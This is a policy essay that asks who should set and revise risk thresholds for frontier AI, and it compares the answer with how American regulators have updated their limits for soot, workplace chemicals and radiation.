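At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute brought together people from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office, and the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's account, participants acknowledged that thresholds involve many value judgements, and that expressing thresholds as numbers can hide this. They wanted governments, developers, civil society, academics and the public to take part in setting thresholds. They also warned of groupthink, because developers' frameworks focus on a similar short list of dangers and other people might prioritise different ones.

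Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice. The usual reason is that a regulator answers, through an elected government, to the people exposed to the risk, while a company answers mainly to its owners. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue that societies should decide by democratic deliberation how much harm to human life they will accept from AI. Because no government has done so, they say, technologists have taken over the decision and used talk of an arms race to justify looser tolerances. They also criticise organisations that work on AI safety, so they would presumably not be satisfied if developers handed the decision to an evaluator such as METR.

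The argument from legitimacy has a gap because AI systems cross borders, so a regulator's decisions can affect people who have no vote in its country. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that American and Chinese firms, outside Britain's legal reach, develop most of the leading models. An American regulator might be legitimate in the United States and still be deciding how much risk people in Britain should bear. The committee is looking for an international answer, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a global convention on AI safety.

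### Comparing one company with another

When each developer writes its own limits, outsiders cannot easily tell which company is more cautious. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of casualties. Under California's law on advanced AI, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A disaster that killed 500 people would therefore be catastrophic under the law but fall below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

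*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an unsigned American proposal, says that AI has "no common measuring stick". Nuclear facilities, by contrast, fall into hazard categories, each with required safeguards. A shared scale would also let somebody add up the risks that different companies impose on the same public.

However, companies could agree on a scale among themselves and still choose their own limits. Comparability is therefore a good reason to have an outside body define the units, but a weaker reason to have one set the limits.

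### What specialists said when asked

The largest study of who should decide is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), by Schuett, Choi and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford. They asked 379 specialists to rate their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 replied in September and October 2024. About seven in ten of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers from universities, companies and non-profits.

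| Who should set thresholds | Average answer |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, but eventually governments | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

Respondents rejected "AI companies alone" more firmly than any of the other 97 statements. They were almost as opposed to leaving the matter to companies until governments take over, an approach close to what Karnofsky and Anthropic now recommend. This may be partly because they strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can affect the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold (1.44).

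Respondents wanted thresholds to be "future-proof" (1.47), which the researchers took to mean that they should get frequent updates. Of the survey's five statements about what should happen as AI systems become more capable, the one with the least support was that risk thresholds should not change.

These results are better evidence against company control than for any particular alternative. Respondents can easily approve of a panel that includes everybody, especially when they rate each option separately and don't have to choose between them. Nobody asked them who should decide if the panel disagreed. Many members of the OECD's network also advise governments for a living, and only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector.

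The survey provides little evidence of what the public thinks. An open consultation that ran alongside it drew 45 self-selected participants. The specialists wanted academics (1.43) and civil society groups (1.28) to have more input than the general public (0.66), and some doubted that lay people knew enough to contribute. Lack of knowledge is a fair objection to having the public estimate a risk, but a much weaker one to asking people how much risk they are willing to live with, since technical training doesn't settle that question.

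### Slow, outmatched, captured or overruled

Critics of outside control usually object first that it is too slow. Anthropic has revised its policy about once every four months, and OpenAI restricted Astra within days. A legislature cannot keep up with that, but it can pass a broad law once and let an agency adjust the details, or let an agency halt a single model while the agency studies the evidence. An outside limit also doesn't stop a developer from acting sooner on its own. The delay matters most when an outside limit is too strict, because the developer then has to wait for permission.

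Governments may also lack the people to do the work. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary, calls for the United States to start rebuilding its expertise now. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposals for federal rules and found that their most important requirements, such as outside audits and tests for severe risks, rely on methods that do not exist yet. There are no agreed measures of loss of control or of self-improving AI, and no body of certified assessors. The institute expects building these to take years.

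More staff would not quickly solve that problem, and developers have no agreed measure of loss of control either. The problem is mainly one of estimating risk, so an authority could rely on companies and outside testers for estimates and still decide for itself what level of risk to tolerate, provided it could compel them to hand over the evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and has a strong reputation, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that it is not a regulator. It depends on companies' cooperation, which does not guarantee that anyone will act when its assessment of a model differs from the company's.

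A regulator with capable staff may come to see things as the industry does, a problem known as capture. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies take in "embedded evaluators", outside experts with much the same access as employees. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. If the industry matches the salaries instead, the evaluators depend on the companies they are judging, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen depended on Enron. Amodei compared his evaluators to the officials bank regulators station inside banks. Karpf replies that those officials are effective only because the government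 requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

His remedy is government enforcement, but the salary gap is a problem for civil servants too. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a plan in August that addresses capture by bringing in government inspectors before private ones (ARI 2026). The federal government would set binding standards, and its own examiners would check that developers meet them. Accredited private verifiers could help only later, once there is a market for their services that can resist capture. This order at least keeps developers from choosing and paying their first inspectors.

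The last common objection is that elections change regulators' priorities. President Biden's 2023 order on AI imposed duties on anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and his successor rescinded it. In November, PBS News carried an Associated Press report (*AP sources*, 2026) that the White House had asked officials at the US centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office. If an administration can pressure the body that measures risk, it may get the estimate it wants without openly changing any limit.

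Legislation offers more protection from political change than an executive order, because a new president cannot repeal it alone. Several regulators also offer more protection than one. But supporters of outside authority partly want risk budgets to respond to political change. If acceptable risk is a value judgement that belongs to the public, a newly elected government may properly revise it. Supporters can still object to unannounced revisions, which companies can also make.

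### What European law lets outsiders change

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The European Commission can amend that threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. It does so through a delegated act, which is slower than a decision by a developer's board but much faster than a new law. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, which they can extend to six.

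The threshold determines which developers have extra duties, and it becomes too high as training methods improve. If those methods become three times as efficient every year, then after two years a developer needs only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations to build a model that once took 10²⁵. An equally capable model would then fall well below the threshold, although the Commission can also designate a model individually. Lowering the threshold would bring such models back under the rules, but it would not change how much risk each model is allowed to pose. The Commission's power to change the threshold is therefore not a power to reset a risk budget.

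Article 9 of the Act comes closer. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Providers must reduce the risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who judges this, but the provider runs the risk-management process, so in practice the provider judges first. National authorities can then check its work. They can require changes even to a system that complies with the Act if they find that it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

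For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not set an acceptable level of risk. Under the Code of Practice, each company that signs writes its own acceptance criteria, applies them to its models, and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. When a company changes its framework, it must record what changed and why, and send the new version to the Commission's AI Office within five business days.

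The AI Office can demand information and evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require stronger safeguards, restrict the model or order the company to withdraw it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If the Commission orders another safeguard for a model that already meets its developer's own criteria, and both agree on the size of the risk, the Commission has in effect lowered that developer's risk budget. It has let a developer raise its budget if it reads the developer's loosened framework and does nothing. European officials may therefore end up setting tolerances case by case, without publishing a figure. That would suit a field where risk estimates are poor, but other developers would have to guess what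 the Commission will accept.

### What American states can see

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A court would eventually have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant, which would have given it some power over how much risk was tolerated.

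SB 53, which replaced it and took effect in January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds. They can change the framework, but if the change is material, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's own policy sets a stricter deadline, requiring the company to publish changes by the day they take effect.

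California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including for breaking its own framework, but not for adopting a lax one. This gives companies a reason to promise less, since each added promise exposes them to more penalties. The law's main contribution to resetting risk budgets is that a large developer can no longer loosen its written limits in secret. It must publish a justification, though the law leaves readers to judge whether the justification is good.

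The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine who must comply, much like the EU's computing threshold, and only the legislature can change them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same pattern. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish frameworks and must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Faster reports help officials notice that a risk has grown, but don't give them a limit to enforce.

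Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state requires this. An auditor may find that a company departed from its framework or could not support its conclusions, but the company still chooses how much risk to tolerate.

| Law | Who first decides what risk is acceptable | What outsiders can change | The state's role |
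|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | Authorities can require changes to a system that still endangers people | Reviews |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, general-purpose models | The developer | The Commission can require safeguards, restrict a model or withdraw it, and can amend the computing threshold | Reviews |
| California SB 53 | The developer | The legislature can change who is covered, with yearly advice | Sees |
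| New York RAISE Act | The developer | Nothing in a developer's tolerance; officials can penalise violations | Sees |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Nothing in a developer's tolerance; auditors can criticise from 2028 | Sees, with private review from 2028 |

None of these laws sets a limit on acceptable risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law, which may explain the omission. Copying existing practice makes the laws easier to pass and to comply with, but it also means that legislators have mostly written the developers' own approach into law, including the assumption that each developer chooses its own limit.

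### The proposals before Congress

Members of Congress spent the second half of 2026 trying to write national rules. One House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create licensed private inspectors called independent verification organisations. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), each of the very largest developers would have to hire one to assess whether the company's framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

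If the federal official who licenses the inspectors defines "acceptable", the government sets the tolerance. Otherwise private firms decide, and each developer may look for the firm with the most relaxed view. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online explainer, says the Act would mainly make companies' conduct visible, though with a serious penalty attached. The Act would also create an emergency authority and override state law in three specific areas.

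A Senate draft would give the government a more direct power. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and to impose a duty of care on AI companies. The draft would override state AI laws, so if a later administration declined to block unsafe models, states might have no AI laws of their own to enforce.

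The unsigned November proposal would move the decision furthest from the companies. Federal agencies, including the nuclear laboratories and the health and intelligence services, would have six months to jointly define and publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. They would model these on nuclear hazard categories and on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models, but would have no authority over content moderation or business decisions.

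This would solve the comparability problem, since every developer would face the same requirements at the same level. It would still not produce a risk budget in the strict sense, because a hazard level prescribes safeguards, and the harm that remains after them depends on how many people use the model and how many try to misuse it. The proposal sets a six-month deadline for publishing the levels but no schedule for revising them, which is a serious omission for a technology that changes within months. The deadline is also very short if the Institute for Security and Technology is right that the underlying methods will take years.

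### Two companies ask for rules

Leading developers have themselves begun to ask for government limits. In October 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which supports stronger public institutions to test models before release. It also proposes combining joint action by companies with government measures to slow development when safety falls behind. OpenAI promised to give details later and did not propose who should set the thresholds.

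Amodei gave more detail on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five principles for legislation:

- developers must assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders must test models and audit companies;
- independent evaluators must work inside companies;
- a speed limit must prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance;
- the law must pace the whole frontier of AI development.

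The essay also calls for a power to stop individual models. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach "certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out mandatory tests. Amodei still thinks that halting AI development altogether is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but a government could hold back one model while work on others continued.

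If a legislature or regulator chose those thresholds, it would control a limit that developers now set for themselves. It would also have to decide how much improvement in safety is enough, which amounts to deciding how much risk is acceptable. If a company could settle that question with its own assessment, it would keep most of its present freedom.

Anthropic itself also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and its methods for making the model behave as intended. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted this and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied. He called six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese rivals seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use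 up about 12% to 23% of a lead that size. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though other news may have contributed.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports another experiment, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Two weeks is a short time to find a hidden fault, but outsiders can easily verify a waiting period, and a regulator could later adopt and lengthen it.

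Karpf argued in September, before this second essay, that Amodei favours regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring rivals to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. The argument has some merit, since Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and Amodei's new essay proposes requiring them everywhere. But Amodei also takes a position one would not expect from a company seeking light rules. Lotz quotes him as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas, which is the opposite of what the Senate draft would do.

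Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei does not really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters because Amodei's case for pacing AI instead of stopping it assumes that careful developers can make the risks "very small". Amodei does not say how small, so a legislature that adopted his five principles would still have to decide.

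### Agreements between countries

Governments have so far promised each other very little on this question. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

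Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Only governments can create a body with the power to enforce such a framework. Until they do, a person harmed by a foreign company's model has to rely on limits set by that company or by a government they did not elect.

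## How regulators of older hazards have revised their limits

American regulators have limited soot, workplace chemicals and radiation for half a century or more. That is long enough to test whether an outside authority would keep its limits up to date, as its supporters usually assume. The regulators' records of updating their limits differ widely. Air regulators face a legal deadline, workplace regulators have none, and nuclear regulators recently acted because a president ordered them to.

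### Who sets the level and who must show that it is met

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Behrens and Özcan compared the regulation of nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four industries, a government agency usually decides how much risk is acceptable, and each company has to show that it stays within that limit. Companies of the same type in the same country follow the same rules, and inspectors check compliance regularly.

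| Industry | Who sets the level | How a company shows that it complies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | National regulator, guided by international standards | Safety analyses, which it must keep up to date to hold its licence | Damage to a reactor core less than once in 10,000 reactor-years in the US, and once in 100,000 in France |
| Food | National regulator, guided by an international code | Records of hazards and controls, plus inspections | Maximum pesticide residues |
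| Medicines | National or EU regulator | Trials before sale and monitoring afterwards | Benefits to patients must outweigh the risks |
| Aviation | National or EU regulator, following a UN agency | Technical tests, written safety arguments and audits | Critical system failures less than once in a billion flight-hours |

Some regulators define acceptable risk by a test rather than a number. A British nuclear operator must keep reducing risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth, so the acceptable level differs from plant to plant. Danish regulators weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks, and their decision can change as they learn how patients do on it.

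Behrens and Özcan contrast these industries with AI, where companies mostly govern themselves and loosely define both the warning signs and their responses. They wrote before American states began requiring developers to publish their frameworks.

Several industries came under strict limits only after a disaster. The United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam collapsed, and modern drug regulation grew out of scandals such as thalidomide. Public anger can lead to a first limit, but it rarely lasts long enough to get that limit revised.

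### Fine particles: a review every five years

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are specks of soot and other pollution small enough to travel deep into the lungs. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a limit that protects public health with an adequate margin of safety. In 1977 Congress told the agency to review each such limit every five years. It also created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, whose seven members must include a doctor, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air agency.

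A review has four main steps:

1. EPA's scientists assess the research published since the last review.
2. Its staff work out which limits the evidence could support.
3. The committee criticises both pieces of work and recommends a limit or a range.
4. EPA's administrator proposes a limit, takes public comments and makes the final decision. An administrator who departs from the committee's advice must explain why.

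EPA has made five decisions about the annual limit, which it states in micrograms per cubic metre of air.

| Year | Annual limit | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 15 | First limit for fine particles |
| 2006 | 15 | The committee had recommended 13 to 14 |
| 2012 | 12 | A court had rejected EPA's reasons for keeping 15 |
| 2020 | 12 | The Trump administration kept the limit |
| 2024 | 9 | The Biden administration had reopened the question in 2021 |

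Only the last gap was shorter than five years. But the deadline still matters because anyone can sue EPA for missing it, as health groups and states have done. The committee's advice also influences courts. After EPA kept the limit at 15 in 2006, a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had not adequately explained why this protected the public, and EPA eventually cut the limit to 12.

The evidence for the latest cut was strong. *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that the committee unanimously found 12 inadequate. Most members favoured a limit between 8 and 10, a minority preferred 10 to 11, and EPA chose 9.

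Trucking companies and other businesses challenged EPA's 1997 limits, and in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Clean Air Act bars the agency from considering costs when it sets or revises limits. States can consider costs when they decide how to meet them. Congress excluded one consideration from the decision, as it did in the Delaney Clause, but here it left EPA free to change the limit.

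Researchers have not found a level of fine particles that harms nobody, so any limit above zero tolerates some deaths. EPA has to pick a limit, but it cannot give cost as its reason for choosing 9 over 8. Formally, each cut has been a re-estimate, based on new evidence, of what the same legal goal requires. In practice, the choice between 8 and 10 is partly a choice about how much harm to accept, which EPA has to express as a judgement about safety margins. EPA does calculate costs and benefits for other purposes. *PM2.5 Standards Mark Biden Air Quality Win* (Jones, 2026) reports that the projected benefits of the 2024 limit include up to 4,500 fewer premature deaths and a net gain of up to $46 billion by 2032.

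Industry groups and several states challenged the 2024 limit. Under President Trump, EPA then asked the appeals court to strike down its own rule, arguing that the agency's previous leaders had exceeded their powers and should have considered the costs to business (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule*). The court unanimously refused on 26 June 2026. If EPA still wants a looser limit, it will have to write a new rule and defend the science behind it.

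EPA could also weaken the limit by doing nothing. A state does not have to plan how to clean up an area's air until EPA officially lists that area as violating the limit. EPA should have finished the list by February 2026. In July a federal court in California rejected its reasons for delay and gave it until 6 February 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). EPA had still not finished the list by mid-November, so nearly three years after the limit was lowered, the areas that violate it had no new clean-up plans to carry out.

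Every change to the annual limit has lowered it, but the law permits increases. In 1979, for example, EPA raised its smog limit from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million.

### Workplace chemicals: limits from 1971

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits how much of a chemical employers may allow in the air their workers breathe. When Congress created OSHA in 1970, it gave the agency two years to adopt existing standards without the usual procedure. In 1971 OSHA adopted more than 400 exposure limits this way. Most came from a 1968 list compiled by a private association of industrial hygienists, and most still apply.

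OSHA can start revising a limit on its own or in response to a petition. NIOSH, a federal research institute, recommends limits to OSHA, but OSHA does not have to follow them. No law requires OSHA to review a limit by a set date.

To tighten a limit, OSHA must also show that existing exposure poses a "significant risk" and that employers can feasibly meet the new limit. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a stricter limit for benzene because OSHA had not first shown that the risk was significant. Four justices suggested, as a rough guide, that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death could reasonably count as significant but a 1 in a billion chance clearly could not.

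In June 1988 OSHA tried to catch up by proposing a single rule covering 428 substances, which it finished seven months later. The rule tightened 212 limits, created 164 new ones and left 52 unchanged. OSHA grouped the substances by the kind of harm they cause and relied heavily on newer figures from the hygienists' association. It estimated that the rule would prevent about 700 deaths a year.

Industry groups sued, arguing that many limits were too strict, and so did the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, which argued that some were too weak. In July 1992 an appeals court threw out the whole rule. The court held that OSHA could deal with many chemicals in one rule, but that the evidence for each limit had to be strong enough on its own. For most substances, OSHA had not shown how large the risk was at existing exposures, or that each affected industry could comply. The government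 did not take the case to the Supreme Court, and OSHA went back to the 1971 limits.

The court's concern was reasonable, because a rule that covers many substances at once can impose heavy costs to remove trivial risks. But nobody had judged the old limits to be safe. The court removed 164 limits that protected workers and loosened 212 others because OSHA's evidence for the changes fell short. OSHA then had to start again, one substance at a time.

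GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by Congress's audit office, found that the safety and health standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took between 15 months and 19 years to develop. Testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour law, put the average at 7 years and 9 months. According to GAO, experts and officials blamed extra procedural steps, changing priorities and the strict review that courts apply. When OSHA gave priority to one standard, work on several others stalled. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that OSHA took about 50% longer than EPA. It also reports that GAO's representative told senators that in some cases the auditors could not find out why a standard had taken so long.

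According to Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking*, the committee's chairman said OSHA had issued 47 standards in the 1980s and 1990s and only 11 since. Even at the pace of the 1980s and 1990s, OSHA would need 160 years to replace, one by one, the 376 limits it added or tightened in 1989.

In 1974, NIOSH recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre for silica, a dust that scars the lungs. OSHA began work on a standard that year but did not adopt that figure until 2016, 42 years later. Deaths do not necessarily speed up regulation. The Senate committee heard in 2012 that the federal Chemical Safety Board had urged OSHA to regulate explosive dust, and that within two years an explosion at a sugar refinery in Georgia killed 14 workers. Three years after that explosion, iron dust killed five more workers elsewhere. OSHA still had no general standard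 for explosive dust at the time of the hearing.

Since 2013 OSHA has published stricter limits from other organisations alongside its own and encouraged employers to consider them. Employers who follow the stricter limits protect their workers better than the law requires, but OSHA can't normally fine employers for exceeding a limit it has never adopted.

### Nuclear power: safety goals and a president's order

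In 1986, seven years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals that come close to a public risk budget. For people living near a plant, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 5 people in 10,000 each year, the plant may add an annual risk of up to 5 in 10 million. The plant should also add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer from all other causes.

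The goals guide the NRC's decisions but are not licence conditions. Because they are percentages of other risks, they also work partly as a rule, fixed in advance, for adjusting the limit. The tolerated nuclear risk would halve if other accidents became half as common. It would double if they became twice as common, even if reactors were no more useful and their neighbours no more willing to bear the risk.

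Engineers usually work with simpler substitutes, such as limiting core damage to once in 10,000 reactor-years. With 100 reactors exactly at that limit, the country could expect one damaged core a century. The government wants to raise nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. If it did so with reactors of the same size and risk, the country could expect a damaged core every 25 years under the same limit.

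During normal operation, a worker may receive up to 5 rem of radiation a year, and a member of the public up to 0.1 rem, about ten times the dose from a chest X-ray. Below those caps, companies must also keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This principle rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, so even a very small dose carries some risk.

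Nobody has been able to confirm that model at very low doses. Suppose 100,000 people each receive 1 rem and the model predicts about 50 extra cancer deaths. About 20,000 of those people would die of solid cancers anyway, and chance alone could easily move that number by more than 100, so researchers could not detect the extra 50.

The last major revision of the radiation standards was in 1991. In its proposed rule of July 2026, the NRC recounts three later attempts to change them.

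| Who asked | What they wanted | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NRC's own staff, from 2002 | Closer alignment with international advice, later including work on a lower limit for workers | The commissioners rejected the lower limit in 2012 and dropped the rest in 2016 | 14 years |
| Three petitioners, 2015 | No more linear model or ALARA; a limit of 10 rem for workers and the public alike | The NRC refused in 2021 | Six and a half years |
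| The president, May 2025 | Reconsider the linear model and ALARA; consider fixed limits instead | The NRC proposed a new rule in July 2026 | 14 months |

The president asserted in the order that the linear model and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis". The NRC disagreed about the model because it found no better alternative with broad scientific support, and no evidence for a dose below which cancer risk disappears. It kept the linear model and the main dose limits but proposed deleting ALARA from its rules.

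In place of ALARA, companies would take specific steps at specific doses. For example, according to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026), workers would need radiation safety training if their dose could exceed 0.1 rem a year, and above 0.5 rem their employer would have to monitor each worker's dose. A company could also decline further protection that costs too much, and the NRC suggests $5,200 per person-rem (one rem received by one person) as a guide. A $20,000 shield that spares ten workers 1 rem each costs $2,000 per person-rem, so the company should install it. If the shield cost $80,000, or $8,000 per person-rem, the company could refuse. If each rem causes about 5 deaths per 10,000 people, $5,200 per person-rem comes to roughly $10 million per death avoided.

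The NRC says it is removing ambiguity without changing the level of safety, and its own analysis partly supports this. ALARA was supposed to balance costs against benefits, but the NRC found that companies and inspectors had come to treat any possible reduction as compulsory. For example, Kathryn Higley, who heads a national council on radiation protection, told the Associated Press that a worker in a respirator and full protective suit moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress, which could do more harm than a low dose of radiation (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*).

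Other parts of the proposal would allow more risk. The NRC wants to raise a standard for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year, calculated for a hypothetical person living at the plant's boundary. Real neighbours live farther away and would receive much less. But the NRC still accepts the linear model, under which 2.5 times the dose means 2.5 times the risk. It has not concluded that a millirem is less dangerous than it used to think, so the change would be a reset of the acceptable risk rather than a re-estimate of the danger. The new standard would still be below the overall limit for the public.

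Removing ALARA also weakens an earlier argument for keeping the workers' limit at 5 rem a year. International advisers recommend an average of 2 rem a year, and the NRC had declined to match that partly because American workers already received far less than 5 rem. ALARA was one reason their doses were so low. Higley thinks the country may need to adopt the international figure if ALARA is removed.

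The NRC justifies the change by "significant economic costs", but estimates that the rule would save the industry only about $9.5 million a year, though it could not quantify every benefit. Comments closed on 31 August, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). In mid-September the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the wider overhaul would produce final rules from late 2026 until well into 2027.

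### Why some limits moved and others did not

| | Fine particles | Workplace chemicals | Radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a revision | A five-year deadline that outsiders can enforce in court | OSHA's own choice, sometimes after a petition | The NRC's choice, a petition or, in 2025, a presidential order |
| What the agency must show | That the limit protects health with a margin of safety, whatever it costs | A significant risk and a feasible limit for each substance | That the public has adequate protection |
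| Who advises | An independent committee created by law | NIOSH | A reactor safety committee, and national and international radiation bodies |
| Time taken | Three to nine years between decisions | 7 years and 9 months on average | 14 years for the staff's abandoned effort; 14 months from the order to a proposal |
| Direction | Down from 15 to 9 | Mostly unchanged since 1971 | Main limits unchanged; looser rules proposed beneath them |

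The deadline is probably the most useful feature of the Clean Air Act because it has made EPA decide whether to change a limit and give reasons that a court can examine. EPA can still keep a limit as it is, and it did so in two reviews of the annual limit. OSHA, by contrast, can leave a limit from 1971 in place without explaining why.

If EPA misses its deadline, the old limit stays in force, which benefits anyone who prefers that limit. Under NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2025), which followed another presidential order, certain nuclear regulations instead carry conditional expiry dates, so they can lapse if the agency does nothing. Nuclear licences also expire, but they require the operator to apply for an extension or stop running the plant. For an AI system whose risk may be rising, putting an expiry date on the permission to operate would protect the public better than putting one on the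 rule.

Courts can keep or remove a limit against the regulator's wishes. In 2026 a court kept a stricter soot limit that EPA no longer wanted, and in 1992 a court struck down hundreds of workplace limits that OSHA wanted to keep. Much of the difference comes from the laws the judges were applying. Congress told EPA to leave a margin of safety, so the agency can act before the science is settled, but OSHA has to prove a significant risk first. If Congress writes a law on AI limits, the burden of proof it sets may matter more than which agency it chooses.

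Expert advice constrains an agency when the agency has to answer it in public, as EPA does. That constraint is less secure when the agency also controls the experts. EPA dismissed every member of its air committee in 2021, under President Biden, and again in 2025, under President Trump. The NRC must consult a reactor safety committee that Congress created, but in November 2026 it moved to restrict the committee's reviews to new and safety-significant questions. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman supporting the change. The change may free the experts to concentrate on unfamiliar designs, but it also requires someone to decide in advance which questions are significant.

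The nuclear case is the clearest example of political control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, argues that the president's orders have compromised the NRC's independence, partly because its new rules must go to the White House for approval. Murphy (2026) reports in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* that Nieh rejects this. The NRC's refusal to abandon the linear model is evidence for his view. But the agency had also rejected a petition against ALARA in 2021, and it changed its position after the order without finding that the underlying risk was lower.

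The NRC at least published its reasoning in 180 pages, invited comments and kept the dose model, so outsiders can work out which parts of the proposal would allow more harm. The Department of Energy had dropped ALARA for its own reactors a year earlier without a public process.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A microgram of soot does roughly the same damage today as it did in 1997, so each new study adds to the last, and researchers can follow large populations for decades. But an AI developer may replace its model within months, and a careful study of the old model may reveal little about what attackers could do with the new one. If a regulator had started work on a rule in September 2023, when Anthropic published its first policy, and worked at OSHA's average pace, it would finish in June 2031.

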